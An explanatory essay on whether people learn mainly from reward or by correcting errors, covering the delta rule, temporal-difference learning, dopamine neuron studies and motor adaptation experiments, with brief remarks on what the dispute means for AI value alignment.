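# Reinforcement learning and supervised learning as models of human learning, and what they mean for AI alignment

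## Labels, errors and rewards: the terms of the dispute

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are two accounts of how a system improves at a task through experience. In supervised learning, the learner studies examples that come with the right answer, called a label. In reinforcement learning (RL), the learner acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and changes its behaviour to score higher, without being given the right answer. Engineers have built machines on both principles since the mid-twentieth century, and psychologists and neuroscientists use much the same mathematics to model people and other animals.

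There are two disputes about reinforcement learning and supervised learning. The first is whether people learn mainly from reward, mainly by correcting errors against some target or prediction, or by several mechanisms at once. The second is about guarantees, meaning theorems that limit how badly a learner can do under stated assumptions. Supervised learning has good guarantees, but many plans for aligning AI with human values have the system learn by acting for reward, where those guarantees may not hold.

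Words cause a surprising share of the trouble. "Error" has two meanings in this literature, and "reinforcement learning" has at least three.

### Three kinds of feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, the computer scientists Barto and Dietterich describe someone looking for a phone signal where coverage is poor. The caller walks around watching the signal bars. Each reading evaluates the current spot but doesn't show where the best spot is, or even which way to walk next, so the caller has to try different places and compare them.

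The signal bars on the caller's phone are a reward. If a friend who knows the area says "stand by the gate", the caller has a label. If the friend says "you're thirty metres too far north", the caller has a signed error, which is feedback on how far off an attempt was and in which direction.

A supervised learner receives pairs (x, y), an input and its label, and looks for a function h whose outputs h(x) match the labels of new inputs. A loss function L(y, h(x)) measures each mismatch; for numerical labels, it is usually the squared difference (y − h(x))². The learner aims for a small average loss over inputs from some fixed distribution. If it knows its own output, it can subtract that output from the label to get the signed error, or add the full signed error to the output to recover the label. Machine learning researchers therefore have little reason to distinguish labels from signed errors.

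In bodily movement, a learner can have an error without a label. A darts player sees that the dart landed four centimetres to the left, but nobody can tell the player which muscle commands would have hit the centre. To use this signed error, the player needs some idea of how changing the commands changes the result.

Whoever issues a reward, by contrast, need not know the right answer. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares the source of reward to a film critic, who can pan a film without knowing what a better one would look like. The critic could even go by an audience's reactions and never see the film. This makes reward very useful in practice for tasks that few people or none know how to do well, but where people can still score an attempt. Barto and Dietterich give the examples of playing master-level chess and running a national power grid.

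Self-supervised learning is supervised learning in which the labels come from the data itself. In its first stage of training, a language model predicts the next word of a text and is then corrected with the actual next word, so no human has to label anything. Something similar may happen when a person reaches for a cup and sees their hand somewhere other than where they expected. Researchers call this mismatch between predicted and actual sensation a sensory prediction error, and it occurs whether or not the reach is rewarded.

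### Ten options, one of them right

A learner given only rewards can need more trials than one given labels. Suppose a learner faces ten buttons, exactly one of which is correct. With a label, it knows the correct button after one trial, whichever button it pressed. With reward alone (1 for the correct button, 0 for any other), a learner that never repeats a failed button is equally likely to find the correct one on any of the ten tries, so it needs (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5 tries on average. A learner that forgets its failures and presses at random needs 10 on average. If the buttons are in a row and the feedback gives only the direction of the miss, the learner can rule out about half the remaining buttons with each try, so it needs 2.9 tries on average and never more than 4.

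With a thousand buttons, the learner still needs only one trial if it is given a label, but 500.5 on average if it learns from reward. The gap is much larger for sequences. If the learner must make five presses, each from ten buttons, and is rewarded only at the end if all five were right, there are 100,000 possible sequences. Finding the right one takes about 50,000 attempts on average, whereas five labels would have been enough. More frequent rewards shorten the search. If each correct press earned its own reward, and the learner could stay on a step until it got it right, it would need 27.5 presses on average.

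The figure of 5.5 is optimistic, because it holds only if the learner can recognise success. Barto and Dietterich point out that a reward learner generally cannot. An option is best only in comparison with the others, so the learner has to try the worse ones too before it can know. A caller with three bars of signal can't tell whether four are available round the corner. If the buttons give different rewards and the learner does not know the maximum, it must press all ten, and if the rewards are noisy it must press each of them many times.

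Researchers call this exploration, which means trying actions to learn what they lead to. It competes with exploitation, the use of what the learner already knows, because pressing an unknown button means not pressing the best one found so far. Searching takes less effort with experience, since a caller who has found a good spot walks straight back to it next time. Barto and Dietterich consider this combination of search and long-term memory the core of reinforcement learning.

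### Where the data come from

Besides feedback, another way to distinguish the two kinds of learning is by whether the learner's behaviour affects which data it gets. In supervised learning, a program that misreads a handwritten 7 receives the same next image as one that reads it correctly, but a reinforcement learner at the ten buttons finds out only about the button it pressed.

In Arbital's *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "reinforcement learning" for any training in which the algorithm receives its objective as numerical rewards, which makes supervised learning a special case. For AI control (roughly, keeping AI systems under human direction), he thinks the most important simplifying assumption of this special case is that the information the algorithm receives does not depend on its behaviour. The algorithm then needs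 no explicit exploration, and its trainers can reuse the same data. He admits that his usage is broader than most people's, but it rightly emphasises whether the information depends on the algorithm's behaviour.

Christiano supports this by citing Barto's observation that any supervised learning task can be converted into an RL task. Barto and Dietterich do this by turning the loss into a reward, so that smaller losses earn larger rewards. In the ten-button example, the learner no longer sees the label and instead receives a reward of 1 for pressing the correct button and 0 for any other. The conversion discards information, and Barto and Dietterich remark that it is not clear why anyone would want to do it.

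The opposite conversion fails in general. A record of actions and their rewards is a good training set for predicting reward, but predicting reward well on average is a different goal from finding the action that earns the most. A predictor could be wrong about almost every action and still give the best one the highest predicted reward, which is all the reward learner needs.

Some researchers play down the difference between reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised learning. AIhub's *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (2020) presents many RL algorithms as a joint search for good data and a good policy, a policy being a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Once the good data are found, training the policy to reproduce the actions in them is ordinary supervised learning. This seems a fair description of the algorithms,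 but the learner still has to find the good data. When nobody supplies them, it finds them by acting, so the search for data still involves exploration.

The kind of feedback a learner gets and whether its behaviour affects its data can also vary separately. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to see and then gets true labels for them. A program that learns from a hospital's old records of treatments and outcomes gets only scores, but nothing it does changes the records. A small child who predicts what it is about to see gets a label without anyone supplying one, and it also decides where to look. A claim that people are "really" supervised learners may therefore describe the feedback correctly but be wrong about whether people's behaviour affects the data they learn from.

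### The delta rule, and two meanings of "error"

Suppose a learner wants to know how much reward to expect from an option. Write V for its current estimate and r for the reward it has just received. The simplest way to improve the estimate is the delta rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, and the difference r − V is the reward prediction error. If α = 0.1, the reward is always 1 and V starts at 0, the first error is 1 and V moves to 0.1. The next error is 0.9, which takes V to 0.19, and the third is 0.81, which takes it to 0.271. V rises more slowly as the error shrinks. After n trials it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so it passes 0.9 on the 22nd trial. If no reward came on the fourth trial, the error would be −0.271 and V would drop to about 0.244.

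Engineers and psychologists arrived at this rule by different roads. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published theirs in 1960, as a way to adjust the connections of a simple artificial neuron. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published theirs in 1972, to explain conditioning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs came to expect food at the sound of a bell. Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, write the two out side by side. In both, every cue present on a trial has a weight, the prediction is the sum of those weights, and each weight then changes in proportion to the error:

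Widrow–Hoff: Δvᵢ = η(target − Σv)

Rescorla–Wagner: Δvᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − Σv)

In the Widrow–Hoff rule, as Hoppe and colleagues present it, the target is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The Rescorla–Wagner rule replaces the target of 1 with λ and keeps the 0. It also adds a salience αᵢ for each cue and two values of β, originally 0.2 for trials with the outcome and 0.1 for trials without it. The two rules are identical if λ is 1 and every product αᵢβ equals η. With a single cue, both are the delta rule above.

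The sum Σv lets the rule explain an experiment by Leon Kamin, who trained rats to expect a shock after a light, then presented the light and a tone together before the shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the tone. Under the rule, if the light already has a weight of 1 and the tone a weight of 0, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so no weight changes. A theory that animals simply link events that occur together would instead predict that the tone gains strength on every trial.

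The shock in this experiment comes whatever the rat does, so it doesn't score the rat's actions. The rat predicts whether a shock will come, and what happens next is the correct answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) nevertheless lists the Rescorla–Wagner model as one of the earliest RL models, although the model's learning rule is the one that engineers use for supervised learning. Barto says much the same of temporal-difference learning, in which the target includes the learner's own later predictions. He says that its simplest algorithms correct errors, and he classes them as unusual forms of supervised learning.

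A reward prediction error is also an error with a size and a sign, but the sign shows only whether the reward was higher or lower than predicted. A caller who expected four bars of signal and finds two has a reward prediction error of −2, and learns that the spot is worse than expected but not which way to walk. Movement scientists use "error-based learning" to mean learning from a signed error in the movement itself, such as a hand that ended up four centimetres to the left of the target. They contrast it with learning from reward, where the volunteer finds out only whether the reach hit or missed. Evidence that people learn from reward prediction errors is therefore not evidence for error-based learning in the movement scientists' sense.

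Researchers have long confused error correction with trial-and-error learning. Widrow and Hoff described their error-correcting procedure as trial and error, a phrase in which Barto thinks "evaluation" would have been a better word than "error". He also suggests that the confusion helps explain why genuine trial-and-error learning nearly vanished from AI research for some decades, because researchers apparently believed they were already studying it. Widrow returned to the subject with two colleagues in 1973 and called it learning with a critic, as opposed to learning with a teacher.

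### States, policies and what "RL" refers to

The ten buttons leave out something that matters in life and in most of RL theory, which is that an action can change what the learner faces next. The standard framework for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), and Barto, in a handbook article also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out. At each step the learner observes a state, a representation of its present situation, and picks an action. The environment returns a reward and a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. "Markov" refers to the condition that the present state gives as much information about what happens next as the whole history would. (A chess position with its move counters comes close. A poker hand without the memory of the betting does not.)

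The policy assigns each action a probability in each state, and the learner adjusts it to raise the expected return. The return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. The ten buttons are an MDP with a single state. With more states, the learner may have to give up reward now to reach a better position later, and after a long game it must work out which moves contributed to the win.

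In machine learning, "RL" refers to this class of problems and the algorithms that solve them. *What do reinforcement learning models measure?* (Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins, 2021) distinguishes this meaning from two others. In psychology, RL is a type of learning in which an organism learns, without instruction, to make choices or predict outcomes from the rewards and punishments it has experienced. Neuroscientists usually mean a network of brain regions that includes the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and the neurons that release dopamine.

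"People are reinforcement learners" could be a claim about behaviour, about an algorithm or about a piece of anatomy, and evidence for one may leave the others open. Dopamine also has a role in controlling movement, and people learn from reward partly by holding recent results in working memory, which standard RL algorithms do not represent. Eckstein and colleagues show how this omission can mislead. They fitted a standard RL model to the choices of 187 participants of different ages in a learning task. The fitted learning rate rose with age when participants had five pictures to learn about, but did not change with age when they had three. The contradiction went away once the model had a separate component for working memory, which accounted for most of the learning when there were few pictures.

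Both disputes matter for value alignment, the project of making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want or value. An AI system has to infer people's values from what they do, choose and approve of, which requires assumptions about what produced the behaviour. When a man keeps going back to a slot machine, an observer who thinks that people learn from reward alone may read the habit as his estimate of what the machine is worth to him, while an observer who thinks that people have several learning systems may suspect that one of them is leading him to act against what he wants. The dispute about guarantees matters for how the system is trained. People can often judge an answer that they could not have written, so developers use human approval as a reward. But a theorem about inputs from a fixed distribution guarantees less than it seems to once the system acts, because its actions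 affect its later inputs, and every change to its policy can change them again.

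## The case that people learn from reward

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and put food outside. Pulling a loop or stepping on a pedal opened the door. A cat would claw and squeeze at everything until it hit the release by accident, and when Thorndike put it back in the box it did much the same with fewer useless movements. Its escapes got quicker over many trials, mostly without the sudden improvement one would expect if the cat had worked out how to open the box. Thorndike drew his law of effect from such experiments and set it out in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a given situation if satisfaction soon follows, and less likely if discomfort does.

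Nobody showed the cats what to do, and they couldn't tell from a failed movement how far it was from the right one. Those who think people learn mainly from reward believe that human learning is fundamentally the same process, but with better memory and more consideration of long-term consequences.

Thorndike's law has two gaps. It covers only effects that closely follow an action, but a medical student may wait ten years for the rewards of studying. It also doesn't explain why learning stops once an outcome is fully expected, as it did for Kamin's rats once a light predicted the shock. The delta rule explains why learning stops, but not how delayed rewards can drive learning. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced to psychology in the 1980s, explains both.

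### Correcting one prediction with the next

A TD learner keeps an estimate V(s), for each state s, of the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by γ. To check the estimate directly, it would have to wait for all those rewards and remember which predictions to blame. TD learning avoids the wait. If the estimates are right, the value of the present state equals, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Any mismatch is the TD error:

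δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the next state and r is the reward received on the way to it. The learner then adds αδ to V(s), where α is the learning rate, as before. If γ is 0, the learner predicts only the immediate reward, and the rule becomes the Rescorla–Wagner rule, as the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* shows.

Suppose that a light comes on, a pause follows, and then a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and start all the values at 0. The light comes at unpredictable moments, so the value of waiting for it stays at 0. An error can then arise at three points in each trial:

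- When the light comes on, the error is V(light) − 0.
- When the pause begins, it is V(pause) − V(light).
- When the juice arrives and the trial ends, it is 1 − V(pause).

On the first trial, only the juice is unexpected, and its error of 1 raises V(pause) to 0.5. On the second trial, the start of the pause is therefore better than expected, and its error of 0.5 raises V(light) to 0.25. The juice now produces an error of only 0.5, which raises V(pause) to 0.75. By the third trial, the light also produces an error.

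| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the pause | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

Apart from rounding, every row adds up to 1. Learning moves the surprise back to the light, the earliest event that predicts the juice, without reducing the total. The surprise stays there because nothing predicts the light. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the eleventh trial, the error when the juice was due is 0 − 0.999, or almost −1.

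### The same pattern in dopamine neurons

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, used TD learning to interpret recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons responded to the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, their firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice was due. The juice was due more than a second after the light, and no sight or sound marked the moment, so the monkey's brain must have been keeping time.

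These three results match trials 1, 10 and 11 of the worked example. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons showed such responses, and they fired in the same way for a morsel of apple as for juice. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the burst, so the neurons weren't responding to just anything that mattered to the monkey. The burst also returned if the juice came half a second early or late, so the neurons were sensitive to its timing. New stimuli also activated the neurons the first few times they were presented, which the TD equation does not explain by itself.

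Schultz and colleagues also simulated the process, with cues at time steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. The simulated error ended up at the earlier cue. From this they predicted that if an experimenter trained a monkey on two lights in sequence and then left out the second, the neurons' firing would dip when that light was due, even though no juice was due yet.

A match between an equation and a firing rate doesn't show that the firing causes learning, but there was already some evidence that it does. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways that dopamine neurons use, often in preference to food or sex, and drugs that block dopamine receptors make them slower to learn to press a bar for food. Better evidence came later from Kamin's blocking experiment, which *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes. In 2001 Waelti and colleagues repeated the experiment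 with rewards and found that dopamine neurons hardly responded to a reward that an old cue already predicted, even when a new cue was also present. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the neurons when the reward arrived, and the animals learned about the new cue, which they normally would not.

The TD account also predicts the middle column of the table, because the error should pass through the pause before it reaches the light. Amo and colleagues reported this gradual shift in 2022, although other recent recordings have been harder to reconcile with the TD account.

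### Learning what to do

So far, this evidence doesn't distinguish between learning from reward and learning by error correction. The monkey's neurons tracked a prediction and its correction, and Barto classes the simplest TD algorithms as unusual forms of supervised learning. Learning from reward becomes distinct when the same error also changes what the animal does.

One way to do this is the actor–critic scheme, in which one part of the learner, the critic, estimates values, another part, the actor, chooses actions, and the critic's TD error trains both. Schultz and colleagues describe a rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze and reaches a dead end only many steps later. The rat has to work out which turn was the mistake. Suppose the critic has learned that a junction is worth 0.5, the left passage 0.8 and the right passage 0.2. If γ is 1, turning left gives an immediate error of +0.3 and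 turning right gives −0.3, so the actor can strengthen the left turn at once, many steps before the rat reaches any food.

An error of −0.3, like the phone caller's disappointment, doesn't indicate what the right choice would have been. So the rat's actor learns by trial and error, even if its critic looks like a supervised learner.

*Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* gives the scheme in its simplest form, for a single state and immediate rewards. The critic's value V follows the delta rule, and the actor's tendency Q to choose the action it has just taken changes by the same amount:

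Q ← Q + α(r − V)

This corrects Thorndike in one respect, because a reward of 6 makes an action less likely if the critic's prediction was 8, even if 6 is pleasant.

Several researchers have looked for the actor and the critic in the striatum. O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004), in *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, scanned people's brains and found partly separate roles, with the lower (ventral) part resembling a critic and the upper (dorsal) part an actor. *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007) presents evidence that rats need the ventral part to learn a skill, and need the dorsal part to perform it but not to learn it. The rat results fit the standard scheme less well because the actor in that scheme also has to learn, so the researchers called the ventral part a "director" instead of a critic.

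### Changing dopamine in people

If dopamine carries the teaching signal in people, drugs that act on it should change how they learn. Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues tested this on 39 healthy volunteers in *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans* (2006). Thirteen took a placebo, thirteen took L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and thirteen took haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. The volunteers repeatedly chose between two abstract pictures while inside a brain scanner. In one pair, one picture won £1 on 80 per cent of trials and the other on 20 per cent. A second pair had the same odds of losing £1, and a third involved no money.

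The L-DOPA group won £66.70 on average and the haloperidol group £61.00, a statistically significant difference. On the losing pair the two groups did about equally well, losing £26.70 and £28.90. Activity in the striatum followed the reward prediction errors from a delta-rule model, and on the winning pair these responses were larger under L-DOPA than under haloperidol. Pessiglione and colleagues then used the striatal responses to estimate the effective value of a £1 reward in each group. Taking the placebo group's value as £1.00, they estimated £1.29 under L-DOPA and £0.71 under haloperidol. With these values as the rewards and everything else unchanged, the model reproduced the choices of both drug groups.

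That result comes from groups of thirteen, and a larger study failed to repeat it. Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023), in *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, gave 31 men L-DOPA, haloperidol and a placebo in separate sessions. The men earned almost the same number of rewards under L-DOPA (39.7) as under haloperidol (39.6), and slightly more under placebo (40.8). Prediction errors again showed up in the striatum, but neither drug detectably changed them. Both drugs seemed to make the men settle for less evidence before choosing.

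Chakroun and colleagues think the most likely reason is that they left out the losing pair. With only gains available, the men would have expected to win something from the start, which changes the early prediction errors. They add that their dose of haloperidol, 2 mg against the original 1 mg, may have raised dopamine instead of lowering its effect, and that small groups carry a greater risk of false positives. Together, the two studies give much stronger support for a prediction-error signal in the human striatum than for the claim that changing dopamine changes how well people learn from reward.

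### Sutton's squirrel

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Sutton put the case in its boldest form. He argued that imitating human text is not a good foundation for intelligence, and Patel suggested that children begin by imitating too. Sutton disagreed, saying that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples of how to do either. He added that a baby may want to make the same sounds as its mother, but it has no target for the movements that would produce them.

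Sutton then extended his argument from infants to animals in general. He argued that psychologists recognise prediction and trial-and-error control as basic processes, but not imitation. Supervised learning needs examples of the desired behaviour, and animals don't get these in nature. They find out only what followed what, and what happened after they acted. When Patel brought up school, Sutton conceded that he "shouldn't have said never", but he called formal schooling an exception that shouldn't be the basis for a theory. He pointed out that "squirrels don't go to school", and he thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

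Patel's best counterexample came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic and preparing it safely takes so many steps that no one could reason them all out, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but regards copying as a small addition to prediction and trial and error. They disagree about how much of what people can do depends on copying. The squirrel example doesn't resolve this, because people could learn most of their skills from teachers even if an animal can learn a great deal without one.

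The argument about infants is also too weak to support Sutton's conclusion. Like the darts player, a baby who reaches for a rattle and misses gets a signed error but no label. Showing that infants have no targets for their muscles therefore rules out one kind of supervised learning, but not error-based learning of movement.

Sutton's model of the mind includes a lot of learning without reward. It has four parts: a policy, a value function, a way of perceiving the current state, and a model of what will happen if the agent takes a given action. He told Patel that the agent learns this last part by acting and seeing what happens, and that reward is a small but crucial part of it. This is self-supervised learning, since the agent corrects its predictions using what it senses next. Sutton avoids contradicting himself because he uses "supervised" only for learning from examples of what one *should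 do*. He therefore holds that reward defines the goal of action and that people find good actions by trial and error, but that most of their knowledge of the world comes from prediction. That position seems much easier to defend than the slogan that people learn from reward.

Sutton also uses TD learning to explain how people learn to pursue goals that take years to reach. Patel asked how anyone could learn from a reward as remote as selling a start-up after ten years. Sutton compared it to chess, where capturing a piece raises a player's estimate of the chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. A founder who signs a first big customer gets the same kind of signal, years before any sale of the company.

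*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, makes a still stronger claim. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, memory, language and even imitation, can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In their example, a squirrel that needs to keep itself fed has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. One simple reward in a complicated world could therefore call for many abilities, without a separate goal for each.

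This makes the seal hunters less of a problem for the thesis, because a reward maximiser may learn to copy its elders. But it also makes the thesis hard to test against human behaviour. The thesis is also only about what reward could eventually produce, and it sets no limit on how much experience that would take. Reward was enough to find the sequence of five button presses, for example, but only after about 50,000 attempts. People have to learn within a lifetime, so even if reward is enough in principle, they may rely on quicker ways of learning.

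### What counts as a reward for a person

In the laboratory, the experimenter chooses the reward, such as juice for a monkey or money for a volunteer. Outside it, people finish crosswords and learn the cello without anyone giving them a reward, and reinforcement learning theory doesn't specify what should count as one. Sutton calls the reward function "arbitrary". Schultz and colleagues treat reward as an operational concept, the positive value that a creature gives to an object, an act or an internal state, and note that this value changes with the creature's condition and experience. In *Behavioral Theories and the Neurophysiology of Reward*, Schultz (2006) adds that the functions of rewards depend mainly on their effects on behaviour and less directly on the physical or chemical properties of the sensory input.

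An old worry about the law of effect is that it is circular, since it is true by definition if a reward is whatever strengthens behaviour. In 1950 the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed avoiding this by identifying a reward in one task and then predicting that it will strengthen different behaviour in another. This works well for food and water, but less well for people's other rewards, since people can turn almost anything into a reward by deciding to aim for it.

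Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield address this problem in *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019). They argue that an animal tracks where it is and where it wants to be on several dimensions at once, and that value comes from getting closer to where it wants to be. On this view, running a fifth kilometre has value for someone whose goal is ten, but not for someone whose goal was three. Water is valuable to a thirsty animal for the same reason. But a desired state is a kind of target, and the distance to it is a kind of error. A runner who knows only whether things are getting better or worse is still learning from reward, but if the runner also knows which direction the goal is in, this starts to look like supervised learning.

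Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins go further in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (2023). They review evidence that adopting a goal changes all the components of reinforcement learning: what a person treats as the situation, which actions seem available and which outcomes are rewarding. They also describe choosing a goal as a separate, higher-level decision. It is then unclear what rewards that choice. If the answer is another goal, the choice of that goal needs explaining in the same way, and so on without end.

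Defenders of the reward view usually reply that evolution supplies the basic rewards. Sutton told Patel that an animal's reward is avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. Other things, such as money, then acquire value by predicting those basic rewards, just as the light acquired value from the juice. Pessiglione's volunteers, who worked for pounds on a screen, believed they would be paid what they won, though they all received the same fixed sum.

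A cue that is valued only because it predicts a basic reward should lose its value, though, when that reward stops coming. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then shows it a new cue followed by the light but no food, and the animal starts responding to the new cue too. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* explains that under TD learning the new cue's value is temporary, and animals do stop responding to it after enough pairings with the light. Money keeps its value because it continues to buy things. But some people practise the cello for fifty years, even though it may never bring them food, warmth or pay.

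Defenders of the reward theory can appeal to further drives, such as curiosity, the pleasure of mastery or the wish for other people's approval. Sutton would add a reward for understanding one's environment better. Such drives are plausible, and evolution could well have favoured them. But unless there is independent evidence for a drive, adding it lets the theory fit more behaviour and rule out less. There is such evidence for thirst, which physiologists can measure in the blood before a person drinks.

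## The case that people learn by correcting errors

Some researchers think people learn mainly by correcting errors, which are mismatches between what happened and what the learner predicted or aimed for. Unlike a theory of learning from reward, a theory of learning from errors often doesn't have to specify what people find rewarding. The best evidence for learning from errors is about movement, and the best-known theory is about the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

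### An error signal in the cerebellum

The Marr–Albus–Ito theory is named after David Marr, who proposed it in 1969, James Albus, who published a similar theory in 1971, and Masao Ito, who developed it through experiments. It concerns Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the output of the cerebellum's outer layer. Each Purkinje cell gets many inputs from parallel fibres, which carry information about the situation and the movement, and one powerful input from a climbing fibre. According to the theory, as summarised in *Learning from the past*, an error changes the climbing fibre's firing, and this changes the strength of the parallel-fibre connections active at the same time. The Purkinje cell then responds differently when the same situation comes up again, so the movement changes too.

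The most studied example is blinking. *Cerebellum-inspired neural network of supervised learning with tensor-based sparse coding* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which an animal sees a cue, such as a light, and then feels a puff of air in its eye. The puff makes the climbing fibres fire, which weakens the connections that were carrying the light's signal to Purkinje cells. These cells normally inhibit other neurons, so once they respond less to the light, the other neurons can trigger a blink before the puff arrives. The puff also triggers a blink by reflex, so it identifies the right response. A punishment alone would not do that, which is a reason not to count this as learning from reward.

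The theory's weak point is how much information the error signal carries. Neuroscientists long thought that a climbing fibre either fires or doesn't, so it could signal that something went wrong, but not how badly or in which direction. That would make the cerebellum's teaching signal closer to a penalty than to a correction. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* (Zang and De Schutter, 2019) argues that the signals do vary in strength.

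### Adapting to a rotated cursor

Movement scientists study error correction by making people's movements go wrong in a controlled way. A volunteer steers a cursor towards a target, and the computer rotates the cursor's path by, say, 30 degrees. Write x(t) for the number of degrees by which the volunteer has learned to compensate on reach t. The error that remains is e(t) = 30 − x(t), and the standard model of what happens next is:

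x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·e(t)

In this equation, a is the share of the compensation that the volunteer retains from one reach to the next, and b is the share of the error that each reach corrects. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the volunteer compensates by 6 degrees after a first error of 30 degrees. The next errors are 24, 19.2 and 15.4 degrees, and the error falls below one degree on the 17th reach. This is the delta rule again, with the rotation as the target. The error has a direction in space, unlike a reward prediction error, so the volunteer doesn't have to search for the right way to turn.

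If people forget a little between reaches, the model predicts that they never compensate fully. With a = 0.95, the compensation levels off at 24 degrees, because forgetting then removes 1.2 degrees per reach and learning from the remaining 6-degree error restores the same amount. The model also predicts that if the computer then removes the rotation without warning, the volunteer will miss by 24 degrees in the opposite direction. This after-effect helps to distinguish adaptation from a deliberate change of aim, which people can drop at will.

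### When correction makes people miss

If people adapt because hitting a target is rewarding, they should stop adjusting their movements once they hit it. *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (Mazzoni and Krakauer, 2006) tested this with 18 volunteers, who moved a cursor by turning the wrist. Eight possible targets were arranged in a circle, 45 degrees apart, and the computer rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise. After one group had missed badly twice, the experimenters told them about the rotation and suggested aiming at the next target clockwise.

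The trick immediately cut errors to nearly zero. But as the volunteers kept using it, the cursor drifted from the target they wanted to hit towards the one they were aiming at. They found this frustrating, and none of them could explain it.

The model explains the drift if the error it corrects is a sensory prediction error. The volunteers aimed at the neighbouring target, so their brains predicted that the cursor would go there. It went to the proper target instead, so the volunteers succeeded at the task, but the prediction error was 45 degrees. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the model compensates by 9 degrees on the next reach, 16.2 on the one after and about 22 on the third. The trick had already cancelled the rotation, so this compensation moved the cursor away from the proper target by the same amount.

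Two checks support this explanation. When the volunteers were told to drop the trick and aim straight at the proper target, with the rotation still on, they missed by 19 degrees on average instead of 45, so they had learned part of the rotation without trying to. When they aimed at the neighbouring target with no rotation, they showed no after-effect, so aiming elsewhere doesn't cause one by itself. Over the first 24 movements, their adaptation also did not differ significantly from that of a second group, which faced the rotation without the trick.

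This is good evidence that reward doesn't explain this kind of learning, because the learning made the volunteers miss a target they had been hitting. Reward may still explain other kinds of movement learning. The volunteers also changed their aim in a single step when told to, which no model of gradual correction describes. Researchers still disagree about which errors matter. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* presents evidence that errors relative to the target drive both automatic adaptation and deliberate aiming, whereas Mazzoni and Krakauer attribute adaptation to failed predictions. Either kind of error would be signed, meaning that it has a direction as well as a size.

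### The next moment as the label

Someone who walks downstairs in the dark and expects one more step gets a jolt when their foot hits the floor too soon. According to predictive processing, a theory that the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy both set out in 2013, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and uses any mismatch to improve its predictions. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, points out that this has the structure of self-supervised learning, with the next moment of experience as the label. A person who made one prediction a second would get 57,600 corrections in a sixteen-hour day, and far fewer rewards such as meals or compliments.

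People may learn language in a similar way. Hoppe and colleagues give the example of a learner who sees an animal and then hears its name. Suppose that dogs and cats both have tails, but dogs have floppy ears and cats have pointed ones. Suppose also that the learner follows the Widrow–Hoff rule with η = 0.2 and all weights starting at 0. After the first dog, the tail and the floppy ears each have a weight of 0.2 for the word "dog". The learner then sees a cat, whose tail wrongly predicts "dog" with a strength of 0.2. When the learner hears "cat" instead, the tail's weight for "dog" falls to 0.16.

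If the examples keep alternating between dogs and cats, the weights for "dog" approach 2/3 for floppy ears, 1/3 for a tail and −1/3 for pointed ears. A dog's floppy ears and tail then add up to 1, and a cat's pointed ears and tail add up to 0. A learner that only linked things that occur together would never weaken the link between tails and "dog". Hoppe and colleagues report that simple models of this kind can explain some seemingly complex findings about human cognition, though a model may match what people learn without matching how they learn it.

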